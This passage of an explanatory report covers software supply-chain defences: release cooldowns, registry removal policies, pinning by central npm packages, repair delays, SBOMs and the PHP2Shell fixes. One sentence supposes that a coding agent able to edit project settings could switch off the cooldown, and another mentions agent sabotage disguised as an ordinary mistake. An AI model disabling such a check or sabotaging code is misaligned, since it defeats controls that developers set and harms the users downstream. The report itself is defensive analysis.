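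These figures are probably too high for packages in general, since Santos-Grueiro included only packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years. On npm, 51.4 percent of the popular packages had signed provenance, compared with 25.9 percent of those from a roughly random draw. Refusing every release without provenance would therefore block much of npm and all or nearly all of Maven Central and RubyGems.

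### The package manager

A package manager normally doesn't analyze the code it installs, but it can check when each release came out and delay installing new ones. This delay, called a cooldown, also covers transitive dependencies, so it can protect a project from packages its developers have never heard of.

The 41 malicious releases Santos-Grueiro studied were online for a median of 3.1 hours, so a strict one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of them. A three-day cooldown would have kept out 40, as many as a seven-day one, because those 40 were all removed within 2.5 days. The remaining release has no known removal time.

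The five releases that outlasted the one-day cooldown came from two incidents, and the cooldown would have blocked no releases in either. It would have worked in 10 of the 12 incidents.

These results apply only to attacks that were discovered, mostly quickly. Santos-Grueiro included only attacks that used stolen credentials and collected them from public reports, which are less likely to include a backdoor that stays quiet for a year and can't include one that nobody has found. The xz backdoor was available for about five weeks, much longer than the usual cooldown. In an older study that He and colleagues cite, malicious packages were available for an average of 209 days before removal. The result of 36 out of 41 is good evidence about fast attacks on established packages, but weak evidence about slow ones.

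GitHub reviewed 21 well-known incidents and also concluded that a cooldown could have kept out most of the short-lived malicious releases. It said cooldowns do little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by maintainers and compromised build systems. Cooldowns may help more with compromised build systems than GitHub suggests, since the TanStack attack went through a build system and an outsider still noticed it within 20 minutes.

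Package managers differ in what they do if nobody changes the settings:

| | Cooldown by default | Installation scripts of dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| pnpm | 1 day, since version 11 (April 2026) | Off since version 10 (January 2025) |
| npm | None, though a setting has existed since February 2026 | Off since version 12 (July 2026) |

The dates are from Robert, who checked them in the npm registry. Yarn, another JavaScript package manager, has had a cooldown setting since version 4.10, according to mcollina's *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn*.

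pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* says that new releases must be at least a day old, but Santos-Grueiro found that this default has an exception. If no version that meets the project's requirements is old enough, pnpm installs a newer one anyway. Suppose Rounding 1.2.1 came out an hour ago. A project that accepts a range gets 1.2.0, as intended, but a project that asks for exactly 1.2.1 gets the new release. The exception also appears to let in a brand-new package, which has no older versions. That matters for agents that invent package names, because a stranger may have registered the name the same day.

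A cooldown set explicitly in pnpm is strict and has no such exception. The figure of 36 out of 41 applies to a strict cooldown. Most teams should probably set one, since it takes a single line in a configuration file, though some installations will then fail until the release they need is old enough.

With installation scripts turned off, harmful code usually can't run until a program loads the package. For lodash, this would reduce the share of exposed direct dependents from 100 to about 67 percent. The reduction is worthwhile, but some legitimate packages need their scripts. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that developers must now allow these scripts individually.

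Package managers can also block code that didn't come through the registry. A dependency can link directly to a repository or a web address, which bypasses the registry's scanner. pnpm 11 blocks such links in transitive dependencies by default, and npm 12 blocks dependencies from repositories and remote addresses unless the user allows them.

These defaults are particularly useful for coding agents. Adebayo reports that Bloom Security found agents installing about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and up to about 350 on a developer's. The numbers come from Bloom's customers or similar organizations and exclude those packages' dependencies. If they are even roughly right, nobody will check each installation by hand. But an agent that can edit the project's settings could also turn off the cooldown, so a company may want to enforce it somewhere the agent can't change.

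### Who finds the bad release if everyone waits?

A common objection to cooldowns is that someone has to install a malicious release before anyone can discover it. If everyone waited a day, the discovery might just come a day later.

This is partly right. Somebody had to run the xz backdoor before anyone noticed it, and Santos-Grueiro's calculation assumes that each release would have been removed just as quickly if more people had waited to install it.

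Automated scanners can find a bad release before it harms anyone. npm now scans releases before anyone can install them, and security companies run their own scanners, as in the Cline case. A cooldown gives these companies time to report a bad release and npm's staff time to remove it. It is unknown how many attacks the scanners would find without help from users, since many reports of past attacks don't separate what scanners found from what users found.

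npm has no cooldown by default, so some people will keep installing releases in the first few hours. They unintentionally test these releases for people who wait, which is useful but hardly fair.

Socket reports another criticism, that sophisticated attackers can wait out the cooldown by keeping harmful code inactive for a week. If nobody recognizes the code by then, the cooldown has achieved nothing. However, scanners can still examine the code during that week.

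### Do cooldowns delay security fixes?

A cooldown on new releases can delay security fixes, but the delay is usually avoidable. Dependabot applies its three-day wait only to routine updates and proposes security updates immediately. npm lets developers exempt particular packages from the cooldown, and its release notes for version 12 list a warning for when the cooldown blocks a security fix.

Tools that apply different rules can still conflict. Dependabot may propose a fix immediately, but a strict cooldown in the package manager will block its installation. pnpm's default cooldown is less strict. If the update raises the minimum version to the repaired release, no older version meets the requirement, so pnpm installs the new one despite the cooldown.

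These exceptions depend on someone announcing that a release fixes a vulnerability. If Rounding 1.2.1 fixes a flaw but its maintainers don't say so, the tools delay it like any routine update. A few days rarely make much difference to projects whose dependencies are months out of date. The delay matters more when attackers are already exploiting the flaw, so a team with a cooldown also needs a quick way to override it.

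### The update bot

An update bot can stop fewer releases than a package manager can. It can hold back its own proposals, but not a release that enters through a version range or one that a developer or agent installs directly. Holding back proposals protects projects that use lock files or exact versions and rely on the bot to change them.

Before Dependabot's cooldown became the default, about 9 percent of the popular repositories that Tanaka and colleagues followed (135 of 1,462) had adopted it. Adoption grew most in March and April 2026, around the time of the axios attack, but the study cannot establish whether the attack caused the increases.

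Many teams seem to have adopted the cooldown because of a warning from another tool. The researchers could identify a reason in 92 of the 135 cases. Security was at least part of it in 83, and in 43 cases the change followed a warning from a program that checks projects' settings. Of the configurations that set a general delay, 64 percent used seven days. No repository gave up the cooldown completely, but a few removed it temporarily, mostly because an unsupported setting had stopped Dependabot from working.

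The early adopters were larger, with a median of 360 contributors compared with 179 for the other projects, and they received more proposals from the bot. Small projects, where one person may be reviewing an agent's work alone, were therefore less likely to have this protection while it was optional.

GitHub's default three-day cooldown has since made the 9 percent figure out of date. The cooldown has almost no downside for most projects, and some maintainers had adopted one mainly to get fewer pull requests.

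Dependabot can also warn developers that they already depend on a malicious release. GitHub's *Dependabot now detects malware in npm dependencies* (2026) explains that developers have to turn on these alerts, which compare a project's dependencies with published malware advisories. The alerts therefore miss malware that has no advisory. GitHub's database gained roughly 18 npm malware advisories a day in the year to May 2026, while npm's scanner finds hundreds of malicious packages a day. Most of those packages apparently never get an advisory, although few projects are likely to depend on them.

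### A hundred central packages

The maintainers of a widely used package can protect the software that depends on it by choosing carefully which versions of the package's own dependencies to accept. In a simulation, He and colleagues examined what would happen if the maintainers of 100 central npm packages did this.

He and colleagues compared two kinds of pinning against an attacker who, as in their estimate of reach, compromises one of npm's top 1,000 packages at random. The maintainers of the 100 defending packages pin every dependency they can, review each update and accept only the harmless ones. With existing tools, they can pin only their direct dependencies. With a change to npm, they could pin the whole dependency tree and pass those pins on to everyone downstream.

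Suppose the maintainers of Invoice in the invented example are among the defenders. They can pin Currency today, but a malicious release of Rounding still gets in through Currency's version range. If Invoice could pass its pins on to Shop, Shop would get the version of Rounding that Invoice's maintainers had reviewed.

| | Reduction in risk | Average share of npm downloads affected by an attack |
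|---|---|---|
| No defenders | – | 1.93% |
| 20 defenders, existing tools | 12.21% | 1.69% |
| 100 defenders, existing tools | 30.09% | 1.35% |
| 20 defenders, pins passed downstream | 51.34% | 0.94% |
| 100 defenders, pins passed downstream | 75.81% | 0.47% |

With 100 defenders, the average number of affected downloads would fall from roughly 230 million a day to 160 million with existing tools, or to 56 million if the defenders could pass on their pins. Twenty defenders with pins they could pass on would reduce the average more than 100 defenders without them. The best results came from choosing packages that had many downloads and lay on many of the routes between other packages.

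The simulation is deliberately optimistic. Under its assumptions, defenders recognize every malicious update and review each one immediately, everyone else accepts version ranges, attackers don't adapt to the defense, and a malicious release stays online long enough to spread through the network. When He and colleagues tried other ways of choosing targets, they got similar results, but they had no data on private applications. They describe the work as a first exploration of the idea.

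The assumption that defenders review perfectly matters most for slow attacks. If all the defenders missed the same half of the malicious releases, the reductions with 100 defenders would fall to about 15 and 38 percent. In an attack that lasts a few hours, defenders wouldn't have to recognize the malicious release, because their pins would keep the old version in place until npm removed the bad one. Even defenders who review slowly would protect their dependents.

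Slow reviewers would delay fixes, though. Passing pins downstream would make this worse, because Shop's developers could be stuck with old versions deep in the dependency tree until Invoice's maintainers acted. It would also give the defenders far more updates to read. He and colleagues suggest paying for the work from shared funds or assigning it to a dedicated security team. That seems fairer than expecting volunteers to do it, and a hundred packages is few enough to make it plausible, but nobody has estimated the cost.

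### Which checks would catch an agent's mistake?

The easiest mistake to catch is a dependency version with a known vulnerability. A program can check the version against a public database, and Dependabot's security updates can then propose a patched one. GitHub's new firewall for npm can block the download. According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Launches npm Firewall to Block Malicious Packages Before Installation* (2026), the firewall screens packages using known vulnerabilities, malware advisories, provenance records, installation scripts and package age. With all these checks, most of the vulnerable versions that agents choose might never reach users.

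A new flaw in an agent's own code is much harder to catch. If an agent fails to limit the size of the numbers that Rounding accepts, the release contains nothing that looks like malware, so npm's scanner would almost certainly let it through. The release's provenance would also be valid. A cooldown would help only if someone found the flaw within days, and flaws can go unnoticed for years. A cooldown does sometimes spare users a release so obviously broken that its author replaces it the next day.

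Reviewers at central packages would have a better chance of catching a flaw because they read the changes. However, the simulation by He and colleagues covers only malicious releases, so its figures of 30 and 76 percent don't apply to flaws. A missing check in the code is easy to overlook, particularly for a reviewer who didn't write the package and is looking for sabotage.

The best place to catch such a flaw is therefore the project where the agent made it, before anyone publishes the release. The ETH Zurich experiments suggest that a separate review could help there, even by the same agent. Sabotage that looks like an ordinary mistake would also have to be caught at this stage, because the later checks have no better way of recognizing it.

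## Removing a bad release and repairing what it reached

A registry can stop offering a bad release, but it can't remove the release from computers that already have it. If a coding agent's mistake or a malicious release gets past every check, someone has to withdraw the release, which can take minutes, and others have to repair each program that contains it, which often takes months.

### What registries can take back

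Registries limit deletion because removing a release can break the software that depends on it. npm tightened its rules in 2016, after a developer deleted a small package and broke many other people's builds. The five registries in the table now give maintainers very different powers.

| Registry | What a package's maintainers can do | Can people still install the withdrawn release? |
|---|---|---|
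| npm (JavaScript) | Delete within 72 hours if no other package depends on theirs. After that, the package must also have a single owner and fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. Otherwise, mark as deprecated | Deleted: no. Deprecated: yes, with a warning |
| PyPI (Python) | Delete, or "yank" | Deleted: no. Yanked: only by asking for that exact version |
| Maven Central (Java) | Publish a replacement | Yes |
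| crates.io (Rust) | Yank a release. Delete a whole package within 72 hours, or later if it has one owner, few downloads and no dependents | Yanked: yes, with an existing lock file or a direct download |
| Go | "Retract" a version by publishing a newer one | Often yes, because Google's mirror may keep a copy |

npm's rules are strictest for the packages whose bad releases can do the most harm. In the invented example, Currency depends on Rounding, so under npm's policy Rounding's maintainers couldn't delete version 1.2.1 even an hour after publishing it. They could deprecate it or ask npm's staff to remove it. Deletion is permanent, and nobody can ever publish different code under the same version number.

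PyPI leaves maintainers more freedom to delete releases. A proposal from Python (2024) would have limited deletion to the first 72 hours, but its authors withdrew it in September 2025, after discussion suggested that Python's process for technical proposals was the wrong place to set PyPI's policy. Maintainers can also yank a release instead of deleting it. According to PyPI's *Yanking*, installers skip a yanked release unless a project asks for exactly that version. Yanking is therefore a poor defense against malware, because a project that pinned the bad release keeps getting it.

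PyPI's staff have a stronger tool, quarantine, which makes a whole project impossible to install and stops its owner from changing it (*Project Quarantine*, 2024). An administrator can later lift the quarantine or delete the project. Because a quarantine, unlike a deletion, is easy to reverse, the staff can act on a report before they are certain. They quarantined about 140 projects between August and December 2024 and cleared only one. However, a quarantine also blocks the project's good releases.

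PyPI now quarantines a project automatically when enough trusted reporters flag it. In 2026, it did this to telnyx, a package for phone calls and messages. PyPI (2026) says the first report came 1 hour 45 minutes after upload, and the quarantine nearly two hours after that. PyPI also estimates in that post that 40 to 50 percent of installations of LiteLLM, a package for using AI models from different companies, fetched the newest version each time, so they could pick up a bad release at any point before quarantine.

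An older Rust package can be deleted only if it has had no more than 500 downloads for each month since publication, according to Bieniek (2025) in *development update*. Crates.io staff can also remove malware themselves, and they always publish a security advisory when they do, according to Harvey (2026) in *an update to the malicious crate notification policy*.

Sonatype's *Immutability of Published Components* sets out the strictest rule. Sonatype, which runs Maven Central, does not remove or change anything that authors have published there. The company reasons that silently fixing a bug could cause a new error in software that already works around it. This is a good argument for accidental flaws, but it doesn't apply to malware, which has no legitimate users to protect.

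Go has no single place to delete a bad release from, since its packages come from their authors' repositories through a mirror that Google runs. The Go team's *Go Module Mirror, Index, and Checksum Database* warns that a bad release may stay in the mirror even after the author deletes the whole repository. Retracting a version hides it from Go's standard tools. People who find a malicious version have to email the Go team. *Go Supply Chain Attack* (Boychenko, 2025) and TechSpot describe a malicious imitation of a popular database package that stayed available through the mirror from 2021 to early 2025.

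Registry guidance also differs on how to handle an accidental flaw. PyPI lists a security vulnerability as a good reason to yank a release. The documentation for Cargo, Rust's package manager, recommends a public advisory instead, because yanking disrupts every dependent, including those the flaw doesn't affect. Cargo's advice seems better for all but the most severe flaws, since a typical flaw is in code that most dependents can't reach.

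In either case, maintainers should publish the repaired version before they withdraw the flawed one. Suppose Currency needs at least Rounding 1.2.1, and the only newer release is 2.0.0, which Currency's version range excludes. Withdrawing 1.2.1 would then leave new installations of Shop with no version of Rounding they can use.

### What stays behind

Withdrawing a release affects only later downloads from the registry. Java's build tools download each release once and reuse the copy on the developer's computer, as Sonatype's *Can I change, modify, delete, remove, or update a component on Central?* explains. Many companies also keep their own copies of the packages they use.

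Public mirrors make further copies of a bad release. An old npm post, *Oh no! I accidentally published private data to the public registry!*, mentions several thousand mirrors that received each public package within two or three seconds. Some may keep a release after npm has deleted it. PyPI has reduced this problem by publishing each project's status in a form that mirrors and installers can read (PyPI, 2025), but a mirror's operator still has to act on it.

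If a project's lock file lists the bad release, the package manager will keep requesting it. If the registry has deleted the release and no other copy is available, the installation fails, which at least alerts someone. If a Rust maintainer has only yanked the release, the installation succeeds as before.

Finished software is harder to correct. Developers often distribute a program as a container image, a file that holds the program and nearly everything it needs to run. An image built while Rounding 1.2.1 was current still contains that release, so someone has to build a new image and replace the old one wherever it runs. Bundled website code has the same problem, and so do copied files, which dependency records don't show.

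Removing all of a malicious release's code may not be enough, because if the code stole a password or access key, the thief can use it until the owner cancels it. Trent (2026), in *From Compromised Package to Cloud Breach*, cites an estimate by the security company Rubrik that stealing credentials was the main aim in about 52.5 percent of supply chain incidents. Trent advises developers to treat any machine that installed a malicious release as compromised, and to use a clean machine to replace every credential the compromised one could reach. Access logs can then show whether anyone used the stolen credentials before they were replaced.

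When a coding agent is involved, repair means replacing every credential the agent could reach, not only the ones it needed for its task. There are few to replace if the agent had access to only one project, but if it ran under a maintainer's own account, there could be dozens of packages, cloud services and private repositories to check.

### How long a repair takes

Most of the time it takes to fix an accidental flaw passes before anyone starts on the repair. Robinson and colleagues found that the median time from an npm vulnerability's first vulnerable release to a fix was 59 months. (Their abstract calls this an average.) The median time from that release to public notice was 71 months.

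The flaw was probably unknown for most of those 59 months. Critical vulnerabilities took about as long to fix as milder ones, and maintainers who knew about them would surely have fixed the critical ones faster. Robinson and colleagues also cite earlier research that found about a year between discovery and public notice. Subtracting that year from the 71 months leaves nearly five years in which nobody had reported the flaw, though this estimate is rough because the two figures come from different studies.

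Once someone has reported a flaw, the fix usually comes out before the public notice. This was true of 83 percent of the vulnerabilities. Another 10 percent got a fix after the notice, and 7 percent had none. The median fix came 19 days before the notice. (The medians of 59 and 71 months are a year apart, but the median of the individual gaps doesn't have to equal the gap between two medians.)

Publishing the fix first gives attentive users a head start, though a cooldown may hold back a fix that nobody has announced yet.

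If flaws that agents add to npm packages today follow the same pattern, half of those that are ever discovered will still be unfixed in the autumn of 2031. AI audits could greatly shorten that wait because they can search old code faster than people do.

Suppose Rounding 1.2.2 repairs a flaw that a coding agent introduced. If Currency accepts a range of Rounding versions that includes 1.2.2, a fresh installation of Shop gets the repair at once. If Currency pins an older version, Currency's maintainers have to publish a new release first, and Invoice may have to accept that release. Shop's developers then have to update their lock file, rebuild the program and put the new copy on their servers. The table lists the best available measurements for these steps, including some from earlier sections.

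| Step | Measured delay | Measured on |
|---|---|---|
| First vulnerable release to fix | Median of 59 months | npm vulnerabilities |
| Fix to public notice | Median of 19 days | npm vulnerabilities |
| Fix to the packages in between | None with version ranges. Stale pins were a median of 370 days behind | Java packages, for the pins |
| New release to an update in a program's main code | About a day if a bot checks daily | GitHub projects |
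| New release to a live website | More than 76 percent had not updated after 16 weeks | Popular websites |

These figures describe different kinds of software, so they can't be added together. They also leave out much of the last step, putting a merged fix into use. A company with automatic deployment can do this within minutes, but a manufacturer of hospital equipment may have to test the fix for months.

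Log4j, a Java package that records what a program does, is the best-known example of slow adoption of a fix. In December 2021 its maintainers fixed a vulnerability called Log4Shell, which let outsiders run their own code on a very large number of servers. Sonatype counted roughly 300 million Log4j downloads in 2025, and about 40 million of them, or 13 percent, were of vulnerable versions. Maven Central still offers those versions, and a Java project that pins one will download it until someone changes the version number.

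Automated builds account for many of the 40 million downloads, so the number of vulnerable programs is smaller. Still, people have had years to upgrade from one of the most famous vulnerabilities ever found, so an obscure flaw introduced by an agent would probably remain in a larger share of downloads. Robinson and colleagues cite an estimate that a fixed version was already available for 96 percent of downloads with known vulnerabilities. For known flaws, then, getting people to install the fix is a much bigger problem than writing it.

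### Finding the programs that need repair

Developers can't repair Shop if they don't know that it contains Rounding. A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a list of the components in a finished program. If Shop's developers save an SBOM with each version they distribute, they can later search for Rounding 1.2.1 in every version, including those that customers installed years ago.

They also need to know which releases to search for. Vulnerability databases list these in a form that programs can read. For example, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026) recorded two malicious releases of LiteLLM at 16:15 UTC on March 24, 2026. That was less than four hours after the company that first reported the attack warned about both versions, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). By 20:15, the malicious versions had been withdrawn and PyPI had lifted its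 quarantine. Someone who installed LiteLLM that morning and checked the registry in the evening might have noticed nothing wrong, but checking their installed version against the database would have revealed the problem.

A registry that deletes malware without publishing a record makes this search harder. The Rust registry's policy of always publishing an advisory is therefore better than npm's practice, which apparently leaves many removed packages without one.

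The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, makes some of this compulsory. Manufacturers must report any vulnerability in their product that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about it, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or other remedy. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and manufacturers must also inform affected users. Under the Act's timetable, these duties have applied since September 11, 2026, and most of the other requirements, including one to draw up an SBOM, will apply from December 11, 2027.

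The reporting duties will help most with flaws that attackers are already exploiting. If nobody is exploiting a flaw that an agent introduced, no one has to report it, however many products contain it. The Act mostly doesn't cover volunteers who publish packages without any commercial activity, so Rounding's maintainers might not have to report a flaw even when the company that sells Shop does.

The SBOM requirement also covers only a product's top-level dependencies, which for Shop are Invoice and Calendar. An SBOM that met only this minimum would leave out Rounding. A manufacturer that wants to find flaws deep in the dependency tree should list everything in its lock file, which takes little extra work because a program can generate the list.

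### Could labels find everything a faulty model wrote?

An AI company might discover that one of its models often omits the same security check. If every commit recorded which model wrote it, maintainers could search for that model's commits and review them. Some agents do add a line listing themselves as co-author, and others work from their own accounts.

These labels are far from complete. Khosravani and Mockus's search of commits and configuration files missed nearly all projects where OpenAI's Codex had worked, and a search of pull requests misses most projects that use Claude Code. Neither search measures how much agent-written code has no label in either place.

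Researchers can easily count unlabeled agent work as human. In a planned study, *How Humans, Bots, and Agents Communicate About Vulnerabilities in Pull Requests*, Rooijendijk, Treude and Wessel (2026) will identify agents by their known account names, remove ordinary bots and count every remaining account as human. This rule is reasonable for their purpose, but if a developer submits agent-written code from a personal account, it will attribute the code and its mistakes to the developer.

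A label may also name only the product, which can run on different models in different months. Developers can delete the label, and the package that people download often contains no commit history. To trace a release to a labeled commit, a maintainer needs to know which source code the release came from. Provenance records help with that, but many packages have none.

Even if the labels were complete, the list for any widely used model would be far too long. Searching for the flawed code itself would be more useful, and labels could help decide where to look first. The search should also cover unlabeled code, because different companies' models tend to make some of the same mistakes.

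Labels are still worth having. A maintainer who learns of a faulty model could check a package's labeled commits in an afternoon, and recording the exact model would take almost no effort. But the check wouldn't show that the rest of the package is free of that model's work.

### The PHP fixes of October 2026

AI is also finding old flaws faster than before, and each one needs a repair. On October 21, 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70 percent of websites, released fixes for two critical vulnerabilities, together called PHP2Shell. Both were more than a decade old, so coding agents did not introduce them.

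AI showed how serious the PHP bugs were. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers had found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but the bugs seemed impossible to exploit and went unfixed. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) also reports that a small team of maintainers had known of the problem. In early August 2026, according to *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026), the security company Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to develop an attack that could take control of a computer with PHP installed.

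Developers can't fix everything at once, so it still makes sense to set aside warnings about flaws that attackers seem unable to exploit. But that judgment can become wrong even if the code doesn't change, so someone has to revisit it as AI tools improve.

The repair took about ten weeks and, according to Pearlman, changed some 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code. A small group worked on it in secret until the day before the release, when the vulnerabilities' identification numbers began to appear on forums. Calif then accidentally published a video of its demonstration, and another company released software containing the fix before the official announcement.

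OpenAI said that AI had found the flaws before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). AI may well have discovered them first, in August, but the fixes weren't ready before the first attack. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on October 17, four days before the fixes came out. Attempts became widespread soon after the release (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*).

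Website operators then had to find their copies of PHP, which usually come from an operating system or a hosting company. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes many spending the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the fixed version and how to tell whether they had it. The US cybersecurity agency told organizations to inventory their PHP systems and install the fixes immediately, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted PHP Research Uncovers Flaws as Maintainers Triage Reports* (2026). An up-to-date SBOM would have made the inventory much quicker. The fixes covered PHP versions 8.2 to 8.5, so the many operators of older versions probably faced a larger upgrade.

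The feared wave of break-ins hadn't happened by late October. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers, but no mass exploitation. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted, since organizations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation had temporarily limited access to their sites. The lack of mass attacks doesn't settle that question, because the quick response may have helped prevent them.

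PHP had maintainers who could do the repair work, but many packages don't. The Linux Foundation started Akrites in June 2026 partly to help those packages, and its founding supporters include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (Linux Foundation, 2026). Akrites coordinates repairs in secret so that maintainers don't receive the same report from several AI audits at once. It plans to judge its success by how widely people install the fixes, and as a last resort it may maintain critical packages that have no maintainer, according to The DropTimes' *Akrites Sets Coordinated Model for Open Source Vulnerability Response*.

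Sonatype has proposed something similar for Maven Central. Its *Request for Comments* (2026) argues that AI has moved the bottleneck from finding flaws to checking reports, repairing code and getting the repairs into use. Under the draft policy, a preapproved group could prepare an emergency fix when a package's maintainers are missing or too slow. Sonatype would then check the fix and publish it under the package's existing name. The fix for version 1.2.3 would be called 1.2.3.1-care, and the vulnerable release would stay available.

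Sonatype's *Central Approved Remediation for Emergencies (CARE) Policy* is a draft that the company may change or abandon. A fix published under the package's existing name would be easier to adopt than a renamed copy. But someone other than the usual maintainers would publish code that people trust because of that name, so the quality of Sonatype's checks would matter a great deal. Most Java projects pin their dependencies, so the fix would reach them only after someone changed a version number.
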